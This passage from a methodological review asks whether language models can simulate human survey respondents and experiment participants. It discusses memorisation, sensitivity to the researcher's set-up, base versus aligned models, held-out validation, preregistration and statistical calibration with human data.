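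Memory plausibly explains some of Qwen3-32B's behaviour, but not all of it. In the ordinary game, where the human rule would have been the right one to remember, the model had no clear cutoff. The mention of a reward for rejecting may have prompted it to reject something, and it may then have miscalculated where to stop. When Bin Tareaf asked the models outside the game whether they recognised the experiment, their answers didn't predict how they played.

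The same model produced a more convincing case in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. People often betray their partner in the last round, when there is no future cooperation left to lose. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating was always better, which removed any reason for betrayal. Qwen3-32B always cooperated in the first nine rounds, but betrayed its partner in 32% of the final rounds.

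A model can follow the new payoffs without behaving like a person. Bin Tareaf had no human data for the altered games, and some people might well reject 45 points as unfair when refusing leaves them only 5 points worse off. The reasoning model whose cutoff was 40 came no closer than the others to human levels of cooperation. The test can detect a model that isn't responding to the situation, but a model that passes still needs to be compared with people.

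#### The right outcome by a different route

The naming game shows how easily a researcher can misread a similarity between models and people. Agents meet in pairs, each proposes one of ten names, and the group gradually settles on one. Human groups do this by trial and error. Six models agreed so fast that they seemed not to negotiate, and in the five with full records, both agents proposed the same name in each of the first 20 meetings.

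Every agent had seen the names in the same order, and the winner was always the first on the list. When each agent got its own shuffled list, the five models still agreed on a name, but needed 75 to 129 meetings instead of 50 or fewer. This suggests that they shared a preference for a particular name and also did some negotiating, which the common list had hidden. Bin Tareaf added the shuffled lists only after reading the transcripts. Judged only by whether the group settled on a name, both versions had matched the human result.

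To reduce the risk that a match comes from memorisation, researchers can use human data that the model can't have read, such as a company's unpublished surveys or the result of a later election. They can also test predictions that follow from the explanation of the human behaviour but that few people have written about. In the naming game, a committed minority can overturn the group's choice once it makes up 21% to 25% of the group. Bin Tareaf could estimate this tipping point for seven models, and none of the estimates fell within that range.

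### Which outcomes and groups have the best support?

The evidence that recent models match human responses is strongest for overall percentages on familiar political questions in the United States and for the average appeal of consumer products. Models capture more of the differences between individuals on policy than on most other subjects. On ten Twin-2K-500 questions about which policies the participants themselves supported, GPT-4.1-mini recovered roughly 24% of the stable, question-specific differences between people. On 29 questions about other topics, it recovered less than 1%, although people's answers were nearly as stable. Including party or ideology in a persona apparently helps a model a lot in predicting views on policy but very little on most other subjects.

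The evidence that models reproduce human patterns is weakest for people's own experiences and for behaviour over several rounds. Ratto found that on some questions about access to services, the models erased differences between groups that appeared in the surveys. A model can guess how a poor person might feel about taxes from what it has read about politics, but a persona seldom describes the conditions that determine whether that person could get a doctor's appointment.

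The groups with the worst results are fairly consistent across studies. Ratto's models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no job, and for racial and ethnic minorities. In the Pew study, Smith and colleagues found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. Verasight reports average errors of about 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, tested 18 models against a large American election survey and also found weaknesses in subgroups. They note that people often cite subgroup performance as a strength of the method.

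Almost all of this evidence comes from North America. Even the human results in Bin Tareaf's benchmark come overwhelmingly from university participants in Europe, North America and Israel. A model that matched all of those results would still be untested for most of the world's population, and behavior can differ between cultures. Offers in the ultimatum game, for example, vary considerably.

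## How much do the results depend on the model and the researcher's choices?

People often ask whether a particular model can simulate voters or patients, as if fidelity belonged to the model alone. But the answers also depend on everything else the researcher sets up. Written out in full, the distribution that earlier sections called P(V|B) is

P(V | B, s)

where s is the set-up: the model and its version, the wording of the prompt, the amount of detail in the persona, the sampling settings and the form of the answer. GPT-3's accuracy on the 2016 vote, for example, depended partly on whether the researchers allowed a third option besides the two main candidates. A test of fidelity therefore applies to one set-up, and a change to any part of it may change the result.

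### The same 85 people in 252 set-ups

Jamie Cummins measured how much these choices matter in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*. The human data came from 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world (the idea that people generally get what they deserve) and one on gut feelings towards African Americans and European Americans. Cummins simulated these people with every combination of four choices.

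| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Model | Nine, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.3 |
| Temperature or reasoning effort | Four temperatures for five of the models, low or high effort for the other four |
| Persona | No information, age and gender only, or a full demographic profile |
| Way of asking | All items at once, one questionnaire at a time, or one item at a time |

The first two rows give 5 × 4 + 4 × 2 = 28 combinations, and 28 × 3 × 3 = 252.

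In people, scores on the two questionnaires, one on belief in a just world and one on gut feelings, correlated at 0.26. In the simulations, the correlation ranged from −0.40 to 0.78, depending on the set-up. A researcher could have defended any of these set-ups and reported a strong link, no link or a link in the opposite direction. The correlation between human and simulated scores for the same person ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world, and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings.

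Some of this spread is due to chance. With 85 simulated participants, a correlation has a standard error of about 0.11. If every set-up had the same true correlation of 0.21, which was their average, chance alone would spread the results from about −0.1 to 0.5. The actual range is twice as wide, so the choices matter, but the most extreme values exaggerate their effect. The set-up closest to the human result used GPT-3.5 Turbo with full profiles and one item at a time. At temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, it gave correlations of 0.17, 0.00, 0.24 and −0.18, which rise and fall in a way that looks at least partly like noise.

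The human correlation is uncertain too, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins split the human sample in half at random, the correlations in the two halves typically differed by 0.24. The simulated correlations typically differed from the human one by 0.26, so on this measure an ordinary set-up did about as well as another group of about 40 people. This is a weak standard, because correlations from groups that small vary so much.

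No set-up was best on every measure. Set-ups that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to have larger errors in the correlation between the questionnaires. How well a set-up matched the spread of answers on one questionnaire was hardly related to how well it did on the other. GPT-5 nano with no demographic information was the set-up that most often came closer to one half of the human sample than the other half did, so it got a correlation roughly right without simulating anyone in particular.

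### Repeating the third GPT-3 study

Cummins then repeated Argyle and colleagues' mock interviews, simulating 500 of the survey's respondents in 66 set-ups. The set-ups used four newer models with several temperatures or levels of reasoning effort. Each persona took the form of the original interview, a narrative profile or bullet points, and contained either all the respondent's other answers or a shorter list without party, ideology and vote.

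As in the original study, each set-up produced a list of Cramér's V values to compare with the human ones. The correlation between the two lists was 0.72 for the original GPT-3 answers. For the new set-ups, it ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. With the same human data and task, a researcher who ran only one of the new set-ups could have concluded that the method works well or that it barely works, depending on which one they chose.

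These figures cover 53 set-ups. The other 13 produced too few complete answers, partly because some models refused to guess a respondent's gender, age or race. Leaving out those three items made all 66 set-ups usable, and the correlations then ranged from 0.01 to 0.86.

The models matched the order of the links better than their sizes. The average gap between human and simulated V values was 0.05 for GPT-3 and between 0.08 and 0.19 for the newer models. The smaller samples may explain part of that difference, since V is noisier and more inflated with fewer people. Still, nothing here suggests that newer models are automatically better than GPT-3.

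A researcher also can't simply copy the winning set-up, which used GPT-3.5 Turbo at a temperature of 1.5, with a narrative profile and all the available answers. In the study of the two questionnaires, the same model at the same temperature with full profiles recovered the correlation less well than about three-quarters of the set-ups. Both studies concern survey answers. Simulated games and conversations involve further choices, such as what the agents remember between rounds.

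### Answer format, wording and version

The form of the answer matters much more than some other choices. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked the same personas "check all that apply" questions in two ways. In one, each simulated participant chose a set of options. In the other, it gave a probability for each option, and Doudkin averaged the probabilities.

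The three surveys whose populations matched the personas gave 128 combinations of a model and an answer option. When the simulated participants had to choose, nobody in panels of up to 500 picked the option in 66 of those combinations. Two of five models produced an American panel in which no one had visited an emergency room, although 22.1% of human respondents had. Using probabilities instead of choices left no option at zero, and it reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons where respondents could choose any number of options. On the survey that allowed only two choices, the raw probabilities had larger errors than the choices for two of three models, because they added up to far more than two choices per person.

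The probabilities are better estimates of how common each answer is, but they don't make the simulated participants more realistic. A real participant would say whether they had visited an emergency room, not report a 20% chance of having done so. The average of these probabilities can be accurate even if the model can't simulate a believable patient.

Small changes of wording seem to matter less. In *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026), results for 100 participants were similar across several versions of an instruction to answer consistently. In *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026), the main patterns held whether the prompt told the model to play the respondent or to predict the respondent's most likely answer, and they also held at two temperatures. These results are compatible with Cummins's, because a broad pattern can hold even when a change of prompt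 shifts an individual correlation substantially, and because neither study varied as many things at once as Cummins did.

A newer version of a model isn't necessarily a better simulator. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 47 models the profiles of the same 100 respondents to a Lithuanian workplace survey. They scored each model on a mixture of measures, including answer distributions, correlations and group differences. Counting only differences larger than chance would explain, the newest release scored lower than an earlier one in five of ten product lines and higher in none.

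Larger models don't necessarily simulate people more accurately. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) compared four models, from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found that the larger ones exaggerated the influence of demographics at least as much as the smallest. In the American survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in people's confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the simulated answers. A team that switches to a newer or larger model halfway through a project therefore has to repeat its validation.

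### Training a model to be helpful and inoffensive

The further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, which Lyman and colleagues call alignment, teaches it to follow instructions and be helpful, honest and harmless.

Suppose a persona dislikes the students in his town and wrongly believes that they commit most of its crime. A base model has learned from plenty of text by people who talk like this, so it may write as he would. But if the researcher asks for a rating of students from 0 to 100, it may write more survey questions instead of a number. Alignment training makes a model more likely to give the number, but it can also make the model refuse, tone down the dislike or correct the claim about crime. Those responses would be reasonable from an assistant, but they would make the simulation of this man less accurate.

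Lyman and colleagues tested this on base and aligned versions of six open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral families. Their first test used 450 prompts that each gave the speaker an identity and an attitude, such as a Democrat who disliked Republicans, and asked for the speaker's opinion of that group. GPT-4o coded the answers, after the researchers checked its coding against that of human coders.

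| Answer | Base | Aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Lectured about values | About 1% | About 40% |
| Spoke as an AI assistant | Under 1% | About two-thirds |
| Gave an opinion consistent with the stated attitude | Nearly 80% | About 60% |
| Expressed something negative about the group | About a third | About 9% |

The first two rows show the aligned models before the researchers told them not to editorialise or answer as an assistant, and the last two show them afterwards. Even with that instruction, almost a quarter of the answers contained assistant-like remarks. Refusals were up to ten times as common as in the base models, where the rate was 2%.

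One-third of the prompts stated a dislike, and the base models were negative about that often, as they should have been. Most of the difference between the base and aligned versions came from these prompts. The versions behaved similarly when the persona liked the group, and the aligned versions did slightly better when the researchers asked for an opinion on cargo shorts. Passing the test on a harmless topic is therefore poor evidence that a model will pass on a hostile one. But the test measures only whether a model expresses an attitude it has been given, which is the easiest form of forward continuity.

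The second test had a human standard. Lyman and colleagues repeated the task of describing each party in four words, with personas based on 1,322 survey respondents. This time the models almost never refused. The aligned versions usually wrote four words and stopped, whereas most base models carried on, sometimes repeating the same sentence until they ran out of space. (Both versions of the smaller Gemma model mostly gave only one word, so the researchers left them out of the comparison with people.)

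The aligned models mentioned social groups less often than the base models, which brought them closer to people. The writer's party was also easier to recognise from the aligned models' lists, and for all but one model the success rate was closer to the rate for lists written by people. Training shifted the tone too far, from too negative in the base models to too positive in the aligned ones, which also used too few extreme descriptions. The human respondents were harsher about Republicans than about Democrats. The base models reproduced this difference, but it was much smaller in the aligned models, so a researcher using them to study hostility between the parties would have missed part of it. Lyman and colleagues conclude that neither type of model is better for every purpose.

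In larger comparisons, base models tend to reproduce individual behaviour better than models trained to follow instructions. Binz and colleagues measured how much probability models assigned to the choices people had made in experiments, and the base model did better in almost every pair. The average gap was small, at 0.11 standard deviations, but in the Qwen family it grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models themselves kept improving. Further training doesn't have to make a model less human-like, since Centaur, a model trained on human choices, also improved on tasks outside its training data.

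Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, tested three pairs of base and aligned models on 59 questions about economics from a Pew survey. When the models answered as individual interviewees, the base models understated differences between groups, at about 70% of the human size, and the aligned models exaggerated them, at about twice the human size. If these ratios applied to the gap between two groups of equal size, the formula in the previous section would give the base model an error of 15% of the human gap for each group. The aligned model's error would be 50%, no better than ignoring the groups.

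The aligned models were generally better at a different task, estimating directly what share of a group would choose each answer. The choice of model therefore depends on whether a researcher needs simulated people or only percentages. Many researchers have no choice, however, because companies don't release base versions of their strongest models.

### Agreement with itself and with people

A simulation can give the same result each time it is repeated and still be wrong. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr examined stability and correctness separately in *Consistently Wrong*, a study of plant-based meat alternatives. According to their research centre's blog, CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break (2026), they ran the same survey in three weekly waves, generating 21 synthetic data sets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and recruiting three human samples for comparison. The study has 11,648 observations on 123 survey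 variables.

| How the researchers obtained the participants | Consistency across waves |
|---|---|
| Model generates a whole batch from one prompt | 0.59 |
| Model builds up respondents step by step | 0.75 |
| Model creates varied personas, then expands them into a larger sample | 0.86 |
| Human samples | 0.87 |

These are average pass rates in the researchers' checks of whether a result repeated. The best procedure was almost exactly as repeatable as the human survey. But average agreement with the human answers stayed below 0.50 in nearly all the synthetic conditions, and the more elaborate procedures improved agreement much less than they improved repeatability.

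Suppose a simulation puts the share of people willing to try a plant-based burger at 70% every week, while human samples give 48%, 51% and 49%. The simulation is more consistent than the survey but about 20 points too high. Running it for another ten weeks would only make the wrong figure look more reliable. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) therefore counts it as a separate error when repeated simulations agree more closely than repeated human samples do.

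Stability also varied with the kind of result. Demographics and broad preferences repeated fairly well, but the relationships between variables, which pattern correspondence tests, repeated much less consistently. The simulated results may have differed from people's partly because the model invented the personas in the most stable procedure, whereas silicon sampling copies them from human respondents. Three weekly waves are too few to show what happens when a company replaces the model with its next version.

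### How trying many set-ups produces a match

If results depend so much on the set-up, the natural response is to try several and keep the one that best fits the human data. This can make a useless simulation look good. Suppose that a set-up with no real fidelity has a 5% chance of passing a comparison by luck. If a researcher tries n such set-ups, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

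A held-out sample is part of the human data that the researcher does not look at while choosing a set-up. If the researcher picks one set-up that passed and tests it once on the held-out sample, its chance of passing again is only 5%.

| Useless set-ups tried | At least one passes | The chosen one also passes on the held-out sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 23% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 64% | 3.2% |
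| 100 | 99% | 5.0% |

With 20 attempts, the researcher will probably find a match that means nothing. The held-out test keeps the risk of being fooled at 5% or less, however many set-ups come before it. (The calculation treats the set-ups as independent. Similar ones tend to fail together, so the middle column is somewhat too high for them.)

Cummins tried this on both studies. For the two questionnaires, the set-up that best fitted one half of the people gave a correlation of 0.169, compared with 0.165 among those people. In the other half, it gave −0.02, compared with a human value of 0.357. With only about 40 people in each half, the human correlation also differed a lot between the halves, so a reasonable simulation can fail this test when the held-out sample is small. In the repeat of the GPT-3 study, with about 250 people in each half, the best set-up's correlation with the human V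 values fell only from 0.877 to 0.804.

Rankings of models have the same problem. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė point out that the best of 47 noisy scores is likely to be too high. So they also compared every model with GPT-5.4 mini, a reference they had chosen before the study began.

A researcher who fixes one set-up in advance faces only the 5% risk in the first row of the table and can use all the human data for the test. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) proposes a form for registering such a plan publicly. The form records the exact model version, the full prompts, the settings, the rules for discarding answers and the number of prompts the researcher tried beforehand. That number matters because a researcher could otherwise try many prompts and register only the one that worked best.

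Vaccaro uses the example of anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. Across 2,430 set-ups, the effect in language models ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative. A researcher could pick three models that all showed anchoring and present them as evidence that the finding was robust.

Horton and colleagues had argued that preregistration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that the low cost is the reason to preregister, because nobody can see how many attempts came before the published one. A better objection to preregistration is that any single set-up is arbitrary, and the spread in Cummins's results supports it. Researchers can meet that objection by registering a set of set-ups and reporting all the results, or by planning in advance how to combine the results.

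The held-out respondents in Cummins's tests had answered the same questions as the others, so a set-up could pass and still fail on a new questionnaire. A researcher who intends to simulate answers to new questions should hold out questions as well as people. A held-out sample also gives an independent test only once. If the chosen set-up fails and the researcher looks for another, that sample has become part of the search.

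## What can be concluded when only some of the tests have been run?

A held-out sample can show that a match was more than luck, but only for questions that people have already answered. Researchers usually want a simulation for situations where no human answers exist. Slumbers and colleagues, for example, ran two of the four tests on their Port of Mars agents, then used the agents for new experiments on communication and leadership. This is partial validation, which means running only some of the tests, or running them on only some measures, and then relying on the simulation for things the tests didn't cover.

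The conclusions that partial validation supports depend on how the criteria combine. For Argyle and colleagues, each failure lowers confidence in the model. Slumbers and colleagues are stricter, writing that a model has fidelity when all four criteria hold and that research on simulated participants would then be valid in that setting, though with many caveats.

Suppose a model has passed two tests, and each of the two untested criteria has an independent 70% chance of holding. On the strict reading, the chance that the model has fidelity is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%, and a single failure would reduce it to zero. On the graded reading, the two passes already give some confidence in the model's fidelity, and one failure need not rule it out, but there is no rule for how much confidence is enough. By their own definition, Slumbers and colleagues can't yet say whether their agents have fidelity, and they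 acknowledge that they have validated it only in part.

The graded reading is better because fidelity is a matter of degree. But researchers can't simply count passes, because one behavior can produce several. In the heart-failure interviews, GPT-3.5 passed on two criteria largely by reciting its persona. Even four passes would leave gaps. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, point out that the original tests did not explicitly require the spread of answers within a group to match. The criteria also don't directly cover whether a change in the situation, such as appointing a leader, affects simulated participants as it affects people.

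### Untested criteria and failed ones

Unlike a failed test, which counts against a simulation, a test that was not run provides no evidence either way. Slumbers and colleagues left out two tests because they lacked human transcripts and evaluators, so the omission does not indicate how the agents would have performed.

The Port of Mars agents have fewer failures on record than the simulated heart patients, but that is not a reason to rank them higher. Amirova and colleagues checked the simulated patients for unrealistic tone and found it, and nobody has checked the agents' conversations in the same way.

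A missing test is more worrying when the researchers might have run it and dropped it after a bad result. Readers can't tell whether that happened or the researchers never ran the test, unless the researchers registered their plan beforehand.

The distinction between untested and failed also applies to individual measures within one criterion. Slumbers and colleagues compared the agents' health spending in Port of Mars with the students' and the two did not match, so that part of pattern correspondence was tested and failed.

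### Which criteria does a study need?

If a study concerns only what people do, simulated participants don't need to write like people. A simulated player who writes stilted messages but spends a realistic number of blocks is good enough for a study of spending. Convincing messages paired with unrealistic decisions are more dangerous, because the messages can lead researchers to trust the decisions. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, call this mistake the fluency fallacy. They cite preliminary tests of a simulated world in which agents kept up plausible conversations while making false claims about the resources they owned.

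Their remedy is to hide the text from evaluators and have them judge the record of actions, such as transfers, movements and votes. They also propose a way to measure the problem. Raters score how plausible each decision seems, and the researchers separately establish which decisions are valid under the rules of the simulation. Then

fluency fallacy = 1 − AUC

where AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid decision has a higher plausibility score than a randomly chosen invalid one. If the result is 0.5, the raters might as well have tossed a coin. If it is higher, their impressions were misleading.

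Port of Mars is a harder case because conversation can affect spending, as each agent received a summary of the team meeting before planning its spending. If human leaders persuade people with jokes, reproaches and promises, while simulated leaders all make the same polite appeal, the simulated effect of leadership could be wrong even though every individual decision looks reasonable. The Turing test would not settle this either, since a message can look human without persuading anyone. A more direct test would show human players messages from human and simulated leaders and compare how much the players then spend.

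Different uses therefore call for different evidence:

| Use | Evidence that matters most | Less important |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how groups differ on a survey question | Pattern correspondence | Human-sounding text |
| Comparing personalities in a game without talk | Forward continuity, pattern correspondence | Human-sounding text |
| Practising interviews | Human-sounding text, forward continuity | Exact differences between groups |
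| Studying persuasion or leadership | Human data on the effect of the same kind of change | Whether a reader can guess the persona |

### From two tests to a leadership experiment

Slumbers and colleagues describe their later experiments as resting on an underlying assumption of algorithmic fidelity. Written out step by step, the argument from their tests to those experiments is roughly this:

1. Agents with blunt personas, such as "selfish", behave as described.
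2. On one measure, the use of dirty cards, four groups of agents fall in the same order as four groups of people.
3. So the agents are human-like in this game.
4. So experiments in which these agents have a leader are informative about people.

The first two steps are true but incomplete. A model that only followed instructions would also behave as described, and the premise about dirty cards leaves out the partial match on points and the failure on health spending.

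Concluding that the agents are human-like in this game assumes that a match on one measure implies a match on the others. The study's own results show that it doesn't, since the agents matched people on dirty cards but not on health spending. The leadership experiments depend heavily on health spending, the behaviour that the agents got wrong, because a port survives if its players put enough blocks into the infrastructure, and a leader can help mainly by changing how much they spend.

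Even a perfect match on all three measures would not show that a model responds to a leader as people do. The tests compared players with different personas in the same game, whereas the leadership experiments changed the game. In an invented example, people spend an average of 24 blocks without a leader and 26 with one. Two models also average 24 without a leader, but with one, the first rises to 30 and the second stays at 24. Researchers who had data only from games without a leader couldn't tell which model was closer to people.

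The leadership experiments can still be useful. Slumbers and colleagues say that language models will not replace experiments with people, and suggest using the models to choose which experiments to run and to predict the results. For that purpose, the agents only need to be a better guide than the researchers' own guesses. The stronger claim in their conclusion, that language models can simulate the results of human experiments, needs more support.

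### Does agreement with published findings help?

Slumbers and colleagues argue that their tests, combined with later results that are "well validated by the wider social science literature", allow reasonable claims about human behaviour. These results include the benefits of communication and of an openly announced leader. They connect the benefit of a leader to Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources.

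The model was very likely trained on this literature. Many textbooks and articles say that communication and recognised leaders help groups cooperate, so choosing an unfamiliar game does little to prevent the model from repeating that conclusion. This is a weaker form of the memorisation that Bin Tareaf tested for by changing the payoffs of well-known games.

Each agent made its own decisions about blocks and trades and was not asked whether leaders help, so a general belief about leadership could affect survival only through many such decisions. That makes simple recitation less likely, but a model could still write cooperative plans whenever a prompt mentions a leader, because stories about leaders usually involve cooperation.

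Agreement is also easier to find when researchers look for it after seeing the results. Groups survived least often when a generous agent led, and Slumbers and colleagues cite research on self-interested leaders that may fit this result. If generous leaders had done best, there would have been research to cite for that too. The test would have been stricter if predictions, with an expected size for each effect, had been written down before the games.

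A simulation's agreement with known findings supports its new results only if the model is equally reliable where nothing has been published. Researchers learn little new about people from the agreement itself, and if the simulation disagrees with the literature, they can't tell a discovery from a model error. Agreement with findings published after the model's training ended would be much better evidence, because those findings could not have been in its training data.

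### The case against heuristic validation

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Jessica Hullman, David Broska and colleagues argue against this kind of reasoning in general. They call it heuristic validation, in which researchers show that a model resembles people in one setting, then treat it as interchangeable with people in a related one. The resemblance may be a matching effect, a high correlation, a passed Turing test or an expert's impression that the results look right. Slumbers and colleagues use their tests in this way.

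Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues, who set out two conditions under which researchers could use a model's answers in place of human ones without correction.

One condition for generalising from the tested situations is that the model's training text contains none of the situations the researchers want to generalise to. Otherwise the model's success on the tested situations may overstate how well it does on the rest. This condition is hard to check for the strongest commercial models, since companies seldom publish their training data. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies in which only one compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human predictions of the same results.

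The other condition is that the model's errors must not distort the quantity under study. High accuracy does not guarantee this. Suppose people spend 24 blocks without a leader and 26 with one, while the agents spend 23 and 27. The agents' overall average is exactly right, and they are only about 4% off in each condition. But they double the effect of leadership, from 2 blocks to 4. In a regression with one explanatory variable Z, such as the presence of a leader, the error in the slope is

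bias = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

where ε is the model's answer minus the human one. Errors unrelated to Z leave the slope unbiased, while even small errors that vary with Z can distort it badly. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and colleagues in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. Putting the labels into a regression gave a bias of about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. *Can Respondent-Level AI Measures Recover Individual and Group-Level Associations?* (2026) likewise warns that close similarity between individual answers does not guarantee valid conclusions about relationships.

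Researchers can't know that the second condition holds without the human results they hoped to avoid collecting. Hullman and colleagues conclude that heuristic validation can't provide the guarantees that confirmatory research requires. They use "confirmatory research" to mean a study that tests a hypothesis derived from a theory, as opposed to a search for hypotheses worth testing.

Success on one task is a less reliable sign of success on a related task in language models than in people. Someone who can define a metaphor can usually recognise one in a poem, but language models sometimes do the first well and the second badly. Psychologists have always generalised without guarantees too, for example from students to everyone else, but they can draw on experience of how human abilities go together.

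### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Hullman and colleagues recommend statistical calibration instead. Researchers collect human answers from a small sample, simulate the same people's answers, and use the difference between the two sets to correct a much larger simulation. This version of calibration is called prediction-powered inference.

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of a population supports a policy. She has 10,000 profiles from that population but can afford to survey only 200 people.

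| | Simulated average | Human average |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 profiles | 0.55 | Unknown |
| 200 people | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Among the 200 people, the model's average is 0.08 too high. The corrected estimate subtracts that error from the large simulation:

corrected estimate = simulated average + average of (human answer − model's answer)

= 0.55 + (0.50 − 0.58) = 0.47

The result is lower than both 0.55 and 0.50 because the model predicted more support among the 200 people (0.58) than in the full set of profiles (0.55). The survey seems to have reached slightly too many likely supporters by chance, so the correction lowers the human figure by the difference, 0.03.

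The model doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If it had been 0.20 too high everywhere, the correction would have subtracted 0.20. Accuracy affects only how precise the estimate is. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, give the variance as approximately

Var(model's answers) / N + Var(human answer − model's answer) / n

where N is the number of profiles and n the number of people. For yes-or-no answers split about evenly, the variance is 0.25. If the difference between human and simulated answers has a standard deviation of 0.4, its variance is 0.16, and the sum is

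0.25 / 10,000 + 0.16 / 200 = 0.000825

A survey without a model would need 0.25 / 0.000825 ≈ 303 people to be as precise as this one is with 200. Using the model lowers the margin of error at 95% confidence from 6.9 to 5.6 percentage points.

A standard deviation of 0.4 requires a good model. If the model also answers yes or no and its errors roughly cancel out, the gain depends on how often its answer matches the person's:

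| Matching answers | 200 people are worth |
|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 99 |
| 75% | 196 |
| 84% | 303 |
| 90% | 476 |

With a poor model, the full correction adds more noise than it removes. Researchers can avoid this by applying only a fraction of it, called λ:

estimate = human average − λ × (model's average for the 200 people − model's average for the profiles)

At λ = 1 this is the corrected estimate above, and at λ = 0 it uses only the human data. In large samples, choosing λ to minimise the variance makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human data alone.

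#### How much does it help in practice?

The gains so far have been modest. Broska and colleagues combined 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Hullman and colleagues also cite two large surveys in which the gain was up to 14%.

Wei and Zhu tried the method on 83 questions from two American surveys, using census-type data for the large set of profiles. For estimating averages, conventional statistical models trained on survey data made the samples as informative as samples 7% to 12% larger, and language models helped less. The gains were generally smaller for regression coefficients, which bear on pattern correspondence, than for averages.

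These figures are about what we would expect, given how poorly models predict individuals. If a well-calibrated model explains a share R² of the variation between people, data from n people combined with the model's predictions are about as informative as data from n / (1 − R²) people alone. GPT-4.1 explained 4.4% of the variation in the 18 studies that Ahn and colleagues examined, so adding its predictions to data from 200 people would be like having data from about 209.

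Calibration may not be worth the trouble, because estimating the model's error takes a fair number of people, and their answers may be enough on their own. It is most attractive when each additional participant is very expensive and even a small gain in precision matters. There is no standard minimum for the human sample. According to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026), the number depends on factors such as the response rate, how much the answers vary and which subgroup is of interest.

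#### What the correction assumes

The people and the profiles must come from the same population, or the researchers must be able to weight them to represent it. A correction based on 200 students would not fix a simulation of pensioners. The model must not have been trained on the answers it is predicting, or it would look more accurate for the people who gave those answers than for everyone else. The prompt, model version and settings must also be the same for both sets of profiles.

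Above all, the human answers must concern the same question under the same conditions. Suppose the researcher now adds an endorsement by a popular politician, and the simulated average rises from 0.55 to 0.65. She has no human answers for this version. If the model is still 0.08 too high, the true figure is 0.57 and the endorsement adds 10 points. If the endorsement makes the model 0.18 too high, the true figure is still 0.47 and the endorsement does nothing. In general,

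simulated effect = human effect + (error in the new condition − error in the old condition)

A model can be wrong about response levels in both the old and new conditions and still be right about the effect, because an error that is the same in both cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. But human data from the old condition alone can't show whether the error is the same in the new one.

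The leadership experiments in Port of Mars are in this position. To correct them, researchers would need some games with human players under each leadership arrangement. Twenty games with 100 players in total would count as roughly 20 independent observations, because the players in a game influence one another.

However, researchers may not have to run every condition with people. Hullman and colleagues describe a design by Manning and Horton that begins with a complete list of the situations of interest. For Port of Mars, five kinds of leader, three ways of announcing the leader and four types of group would give 60 versions of the game. If researchers chose 12 at random and ran them with people, they could use the simulation's average error in those 12 to estimate its average error in all 60, with a confidence interval. This works even if the model has memorised some of the situations,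 because the random choice makes the tested versions representative of the rest. The estimate doesn't show which of the other 48 predictions are wrong, and it doesn't apply to games outside the list.

*Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* adds the safeguard of using the corrected model only after it passes an equivalence test. A pass supports the model's estimates of averages but doesn't show that it simulates individuals realistically.

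### Exploratory use

A study can tolerate much more error if its only purpose is to find ideas to test on people. Argyle and colleagues suggested using silicon samples to try out question wording, choose between measures, find relationships worth examining and plan an analysis. Researchers study human participants afterwards, so a wrong idea wastes time and money but doesn't end up as a finding about people.

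Some of these uses hardly depend on fidelity. If a simulated participant misunderstands a question, the researcher can reread the question and decide whether a person might do the same. Jessica Hullman, in *Validating language models as study participants*, suggests using a model to challenge the researcher's expectations. The model could generate artificial data sets in which an effect is small, or exists only for a few people, and the researcher could check whether the planned sample and analysis would still work.

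Using a simulation to choose the most promising hypotheses depends much more on fidelity. Suppose a researcher has 100 ideas for helping groups cooperate, of which 10 work. In a comparison with 156 published experiments, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but their false-alarm rate was up to 83%. At those rates, the researcher would select about 8 of the 10 good ideas and 75 of the 90 bad ones. Only about 10% of the selected ideas would work, about the same proportion as in the original 100.

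With a false-alarm rate of 30%, it would select 27 bad ideas along with the 8 good ones, and 23% of the selection would work, which would more than double the researcher's chances. Some effects that are not significant in people may still be real, so the 83% probably overstates the problem. Large effects are easier to find. In four simulated experiments by Manning and colleagues, the model correctly predicted the direction of 10 out of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones.

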